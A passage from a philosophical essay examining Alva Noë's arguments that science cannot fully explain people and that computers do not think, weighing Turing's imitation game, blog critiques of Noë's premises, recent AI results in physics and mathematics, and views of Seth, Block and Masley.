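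Matthen is right that the conclusion does not follow. His example does not refute it, though, because both men have bodies and can walk around, and their views change in similar ways as they move. By Noë's account, both should be conscious. Dreaming is a harder case for Noë, because a sleeper lies still with closed eyes and hardly interacts with anything, yet has vivid experiences. Noë discussed this in *Action in Perception* and suggested that the details of dreams shift from one moment to the next because the brain is working without the world to keep them stable. That may explain why dreams differ from waking life, but in saying it Noë comes close to admitting that a brain can produce some kind of experience by itself.

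Noë could give up this claim about consciousness and keep most of *The Entanglement*. Even if consciousness were wholly in the brain, people would still change by reflecting on what they do, and their brains would change too.

### What an incomplete science can explain

Noë does not reject a science of the human, despite the forceful passage on page 200. The abstract refers to limits on what such a science can do "on its own". He told Berger that people are more likely to arrive at a plausible biology of human beings by trying to understand art, and he told Kargin and Zahn that cognitive scientists ought to use the concept of style. He wants scientists to work with a richer idea of their subject, which suggests he thinks they have one.

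It is less clear how much Noë shows by denying that science can give a complete account of human nature, since no science covers every fact about its subject. He must mean that an account of people cannot be final, because people will change, some of them in response to the account itself. But influenza viruses also keep changing, partly in response to the immunity people get from vaccines, and virologists explain how this happens. The difficulty must therefore come from people's understanding of what others say about them, which viruses lack, and not from change alone.

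Even that difficulty has limits, as the American social scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will get *x* per cent of the vote, and some voters react to it, so the candidate gets *f*(*x*) per cent. Suppose also that *f* is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the result. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100, so *f*(*x*) must equal *x* for some forecast from 0 to 100. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. In this case, at least, a pollster who publishes that figure will be right even though voters react to it.

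Simon's pollster has to know who the candidates are as well as how voters will react. Noë can answer that artists and philosophers change the options people choose between. When he first heard the Sex Pistols, he thought they were not playing music. No sociologist in 1950 could have forecast how many teenagers would be punks, because nobody had the idea of a punk. Karl Popper made a more general version of this argument in the 1950s. People's knowledge affects what happens in history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will only come to know later, so nobody can predict the course of history. His argument is the strongest support available for Noë's conclusion. Popper did not think it ruled out social science, and he expected economists, for instance, to go on testing their theories.

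Like any other theory of people, a computational model of how they recognize faces or choose words may explain an ability correctly, but its makers may have to revise it when people's habits change. The lack of a complete account of human beings also does not show that a computer cannot think, since people think without having a complete account of themselves.

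## Noë's argument that computers do not think

In *The Entanglement*, Noë denies that AI can give a complete account of human beings. He goes further in *Rage against the machine*, an October 2024 essay for *Aeon*, where he denies that computers think. He says they "don't actually do anything", not even compute. People use them to calculate and write, much as they use maps to find their way, and in his view any intelligence involved belongs to the users and inventors.

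Noë's main reason for denying that computers think comes from the book. In human beings, doing something is entangled with reflecting on it, and he thinks nothing of this kind happens in a computer. He blames the British mathematician Alan Turing for making this easy to overlook.

### Turing's two substitutions

In 1950 Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss, and proposed one that people could settle by experiment. He described a party game, the Imitation Game, in which an interrogator tries to work out which of two people is a man and which is a woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator and the man tries to mislead. The interrogator sits in another room and reads typed answers, so he can't identify the players by their voices. Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

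Noë points out that the interrogator in this game is not trying to detect a machine. Later in the paper Turing puts a man in the woman's part, and most readers now think of the test as a machine against a human, but Noë's argument does not depend on the difference. He also thinks that Turing saw something important. Nobody has ever proved that other people think. People take it for granted, and Turing expected them to do the same with machines once machines became part of their lives.

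Noë's first objection is that nobody can define a formal procedure without first settling what its inputs and outputs are. A Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of computation, is a formal system. It has a finite alphabet of symbols and a finite set of rules for combining them, and its designer must specify both by their physical properties alone. Long division works this way, because a pupil can do it by following rules about which marks to write under which others, without knowing what the numbers count.

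Noë thinks that this is impossible for speech, which he describes as "breathy, hot movement" that people make together because of what they need, feel and want. Typed messages, by contrast, consist of characters from a fixed set, so Turing made it seem possible for a machine to join in human conversation by having the players type. Noë takes the underlying difficulty from the philosopher Ned Block, who called it the problem of inputs and outputs. Block asked how anyone who defines a mind by its inputs and outputs could describe these without excluding some creatures that have minds or including things that have none.

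Noë presents the typing in Turing's imitation game as a way of making the game harder, but Turing's stated reason was to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. Their real disagreement is over this separation, because Noë thinks talking is a bodily skill, closer to dancing than to texting.

Noë's claim that nobody can formally specify speech is too strong as it stands. A computer can record speech as a list of air pressures, measured thousands of times a second and each stored as one of a finite set of numbers. By the time the essay appeared, OpenAI had released a model that took in sound and answered aloud without first turning speech into text. Noë can reply that a list of air pressures leaves out what a speaker is doing, such as teasing a friend. But a list of letters leaves that out too, and friends often tease each other by text. Noë's own account of writing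 also weakens the contrast between speech and writing, since he holds that people treated speech as something they could write down before anyone wrote.

His second complaint is that Turing replaced real human exchange with a game. For a computer scientist, a game has fixed rules, a score and a clear winner. Noë replies that games are also contests that test people and expose their weaknesses. A child playing competitive chess may be anxious enough to feel sick, and he thinks a game in which this could never happen would not be a human game.

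This is a fair description of chess programs, but it does not fit the Imitation Game very well, because the interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's sample conversations, the interrogator asks a player who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the player answers that it would not scan. Turing's test therefore already included discussion of word choice, which is one of Noë's main examples of what machines lack.

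### Pianists and player pianos

Noë's favourite example in the essay is playing the piano. A piano has about 12,000 parts, and its design reflects one culture's idea of which notes and intervals count as music. A beginner has to adapt her posture, hands and feet to the keyboard. If she could adapt completely, she would become a player piano, which plays by itself. Noë says that nobody can or will. Pianists struggle with the instrument, sometimes slapping it or shouting, and they make music out of that struggle.

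Noë also argues that talk is never simply a matter of following rules. It includes objecting to a word or demanding that someone put a point differently. He thinks speakers who never struggled with talk would have at most a "shell or semblance" of human life with language, and that this describes large language models.

Noë writes that "flow eludes us." Dreyfus, by contrast, thought that experts usually act without reflecting, and he used this to argue against AI researchers who took skill to be a matter of following rules. He thought machines lacked the ease with which people do things. Noë agrees with him about rules, but thinks that machines lack the difficulty people have in doing things.

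Noë traces this difficulty to something more basic than reflection, the capacity to be disturbed. He quotes the philosopher of biology Hans Jonas, who held that an organism's irritability is the beginning of its having a world. An animal that nothing disturbed would have no reason to do anything, and Noë concludes that without disturbance there would be no language, games or consciousness. Computers, he says, "don't have concerns of their own, and they make no new games". Engineers built programs that make the moves in chess, but it is people who care about winning.

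Taken literally, the remark about games is false. In 2007 Ludi, a program written by Cameron Browne, invented Yavalath, a board game in which a player wins by getting four pieces in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher later sold the game. Ludi combined rules from existing games and kept the combinations that scored well on measures Browne had based on people's preferences. Noë could fairly reply that Ludi had no use for Yavalath and that only people enjoy playing it. But then his remark about new games adds nothing to his claim that computers have no concerns.

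### The argument in four steps

Noë does not set out his argument in steps. Siddharth Muthukrishnan did it for him in a comment on Leiter Reports' *Computers plainly can’t think*, a post on a philosophy blog that quoted part of the essay. Slightly reworded, his reconstruction runs:

1. Human cognition is entangled, meaning that what people do is inseparable from their reflecting on whether to do it and by what standards.
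2. The cognition of computers, including language models, is not entangled.
3. Nothing can think or do anything unless its cognition is entangled.
4. Therefore, computers do not think or do anything.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 matters only as a reason to believe premise 3, and a weak one. All human thinkers have livers, but it doesn't follow that thinking requires a liver. Noë has to explain why entanglement is essential to thinking itself, and not just a feature of human beings.

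Muthukrishnan found premise 3 far too strong. When he is absorbed in a well-defined mathematical problem, he does not ask whether it is a good problem or whether the rules of mathematics are justified. When he drives, he does not usually question the rules of the road. Yet he is surely thinking in the first case and doing something in the second. Noë can answer that he only calls human activity "always (at least potentially)" a site of conflict, and that a driver could reflect even when he does not. But if the ability to reflect is enough for people, it should be enough for computers. Noë would then have to show that computers lack this ability, and Muthukrishnan argued that they have it, since anyone can ask a model whether a problem is worth solving.

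Animals raise another difficulty for premise 3. Shane M. Wilkins asked about shellfish, which presumably do not reflect on what they do, although something cognitive must happen between their perceiving and their behaving. Another commenter suggested that Noë might follow Aristotle and say that animals perceive and desire but do not reflect. On this view, a shellfish does not "cognize" if the word means engaging in activities that also make reflection possible. This view is consistent, but it makes Noë's conclusion much less interesting, because if "thinking" means what only reflective creatures do, a computer could fail to think and still do everything a shellfish does and much more.

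Noë's use of Jonas makes this problem worse. A clam that snaps shut when touched is irritable in Jonas's sense, so it meets the condition Noë takes from him, which is having something at stake. But the clam cannot reflect, so it does not meet the condition in premise 3. The essay therefore contains two different requirements for having a mind. Noë treats them as one because human beings meet both, but a computer might be able to reflect without having anything at stake.

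### Criticism and invention

Muthukrishnan also rejected premise 2. He pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, would notice when a mathematical problem was badly worded and ask for clarification. Another commenter found metaphors and assertions in the essay but no argument that machines cannot scrutinize what they do. Cognitive scientists already describe such self-control as an algorithm. The commenter compared ordinary language models to people's fast, automatic thinking, and OpenAI's o1, which worked through problems step by step, to their slower reflection. The commenter suspected that the two together would produce the conflict and scrutiny that Noë called impossible.

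Models have improved a great deal since then. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with access to the web, solved 49 of them. The researchers at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found that the experts' solutions to those problems contained subtle errors and the model's answers were right.

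This shows how well the model calculates, but it is only weak evidence of criticism, because the model gave its own answers and the physicists found the mistakes when they rechecked their work. Without web access, the same model wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible. That result is more relevant, because rejecting a problem involves taking a view of it as well as working on it.

Chandra and colleagues also report impressions that support Noë's argument. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. Agents are also not good at replacing a problem that turns out to be too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting, as a good researcher would. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions and others may have had different experiences. If these impressions are right, the agents are weak at judging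 what is worth doing, which is a large part of what Muthukrishnan meant by reflection. But this weakness is a matter of degree and may already vary by subject. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in mathematics in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with very little human help.

The evidence about invention is stronger. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Researchers in this area rely on codes, which write out information at length so that someone can check it by reading only a few places. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked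 on the conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. In her first reactions, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones she and her colleagues had been using.

She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. It cited earlier work without saying why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. Noë could use this to support his argument, since people who talk to each other have to deal with being misunderstood, and the paper shows little sign of trying to. However, human mathematicians also write unreadable papers, and nobody concludes that they were not thinking when they found the proofs.

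One of the 2024 commenters granted that language models were "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for programs that string words together without understanding them. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, after Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove a more general form of that hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

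These results make it very hard to maintain that computers cannot invent anything, and almost as hard to maintain that they cannot criticize. But they do not show that anything matters to a computer. Khot posed the conjecture, and mathematicians cared about it for more than twenty years. When the proof came out, Aaronson guessed that Moshkovitz was probably feeling every emotion there is, including some satisfaction that the conjecture was true, as she had always believed. Nothing in the proof suggests that the model felt any of this.

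### Struggle and desire

One commenter on Leiter Reports defended Noë by basing the argument entirely on what matters to a thinker. On this reading, the main thing computers lack is struggle. Playing the piano takes not just the right notes but someone who has to get two hands to move together, and who can feel sick with nerves, rage at the piano or at herself, and be proud or ashamed of how others see her.

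An opponent replied that finding a task difficult is itself a way of reflecting on it. A machine that wrote its own program for learning the piano might rate Bach as hard and Busoni as diabolical, even without feeling frustrated. The defender answered that people struggle because they want to succeed. The defender argued that a machine cannot want to eat unless it eats because it needs nourishment, and likewise cannot want to win at chess or master the piano unless it has the kind of social life in which those desires arise.

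Noë seems to accept something like this. In the abstract for a 2025 lecture at Stanford University, he placed consciousness "in the midst of feeling, longing, striving, coping" and wrote that, like love, it is the unfinished work of coming into a relationship. He was also writing about AI at the time.

The argument from struggle makes premise 2 much easier to believe, since few people think that a chess program wants to win. Premise 3 then has to be that nothing can think unless something matters to it. A bored pupil doing long division is not a counterexample, because she still wants to finish and go home. Noë's best argument would be that nothing counts as a mistake without someone's purposes. If a pocket calculator shows 5 when someone adds 2 and 2, the display is wrong only because people use calculators for adding. Perhaps a computer's answers are right or wrong only for its users, and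 the users, not the computer, do the thinking.

That is plausible for a pocket calculator. It is harder to believe when a model's answer contradicts the experts' and turns out to be right, because the users did not already have the correct answer. Noë could say that they still supplied the standard, since they wanted the true answer and knew how to check for it. But a teacher who sets a problem also supplies the standard, and the pupil still does the thinking.

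The opponent's last question was why machines could not have desires or a social life. The question is fair because Noë's claim is about all possible computers, not only existing ones. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that returned to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Hardly anyone would say that they were hungry. A robot with a flat battery stops until someone recharges it, whereas an animal that stops eating dies. This difference gives Noë a reason to connect desire with living bodies, but it does not show that nobody could build a machine that had to keep itself going as an animal does. The defender admitted to not knowing what it would mean to program a machine to have desires or a social life.

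Having a body, needs and company does not guarantee reflection either. Another commenter remarked that bees and ants have all three, and would be superb thinkers if these were enough.

### Thinking without feeling

Some people who share Noë's doubts about machine consciousness do not share his conclusion about thinking. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in January 2026 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He reasons that a brain's primary function is to keep its body alive, and that emotions and moods come from the brain's predictions about how the body is doing. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for this. But he thinks of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and he allows that AI systems have some, "since they can certainly do things". Noë denies that they can do things. Block, whom Noë cites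 against Turing, has since taken a view of consciousness similar to Seth's. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) maintain that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience.

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) departs further from Noë than Seth does. He argues that thinking mostly does not depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it needs only what Block called access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a system at once. He does not claim that models have experiences. Masley adds that "computer" was once a job title, and that nobody now objects to saying a laptop computes or a forklift lifts things. In his view, such words mislead only when they suggest abilities that a machine does not have.

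A distinction Seth makes helps explain where Noë and Masley disagree. A computer simulation of a rainstorm makes nothing wet, and Seth thinks that, for the same reason, a simulated brain would not be conscious. But he makes an exception for processes that are themselves computations. A program that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Finding a proof seems to be like adding, since a proof is equally valid whoever or whatever produced it. Playing the piano as Noë describes it, with nerves and sore hands in front of an audience, is more like a rainstorm, in that simulating it is not the same as doing it.
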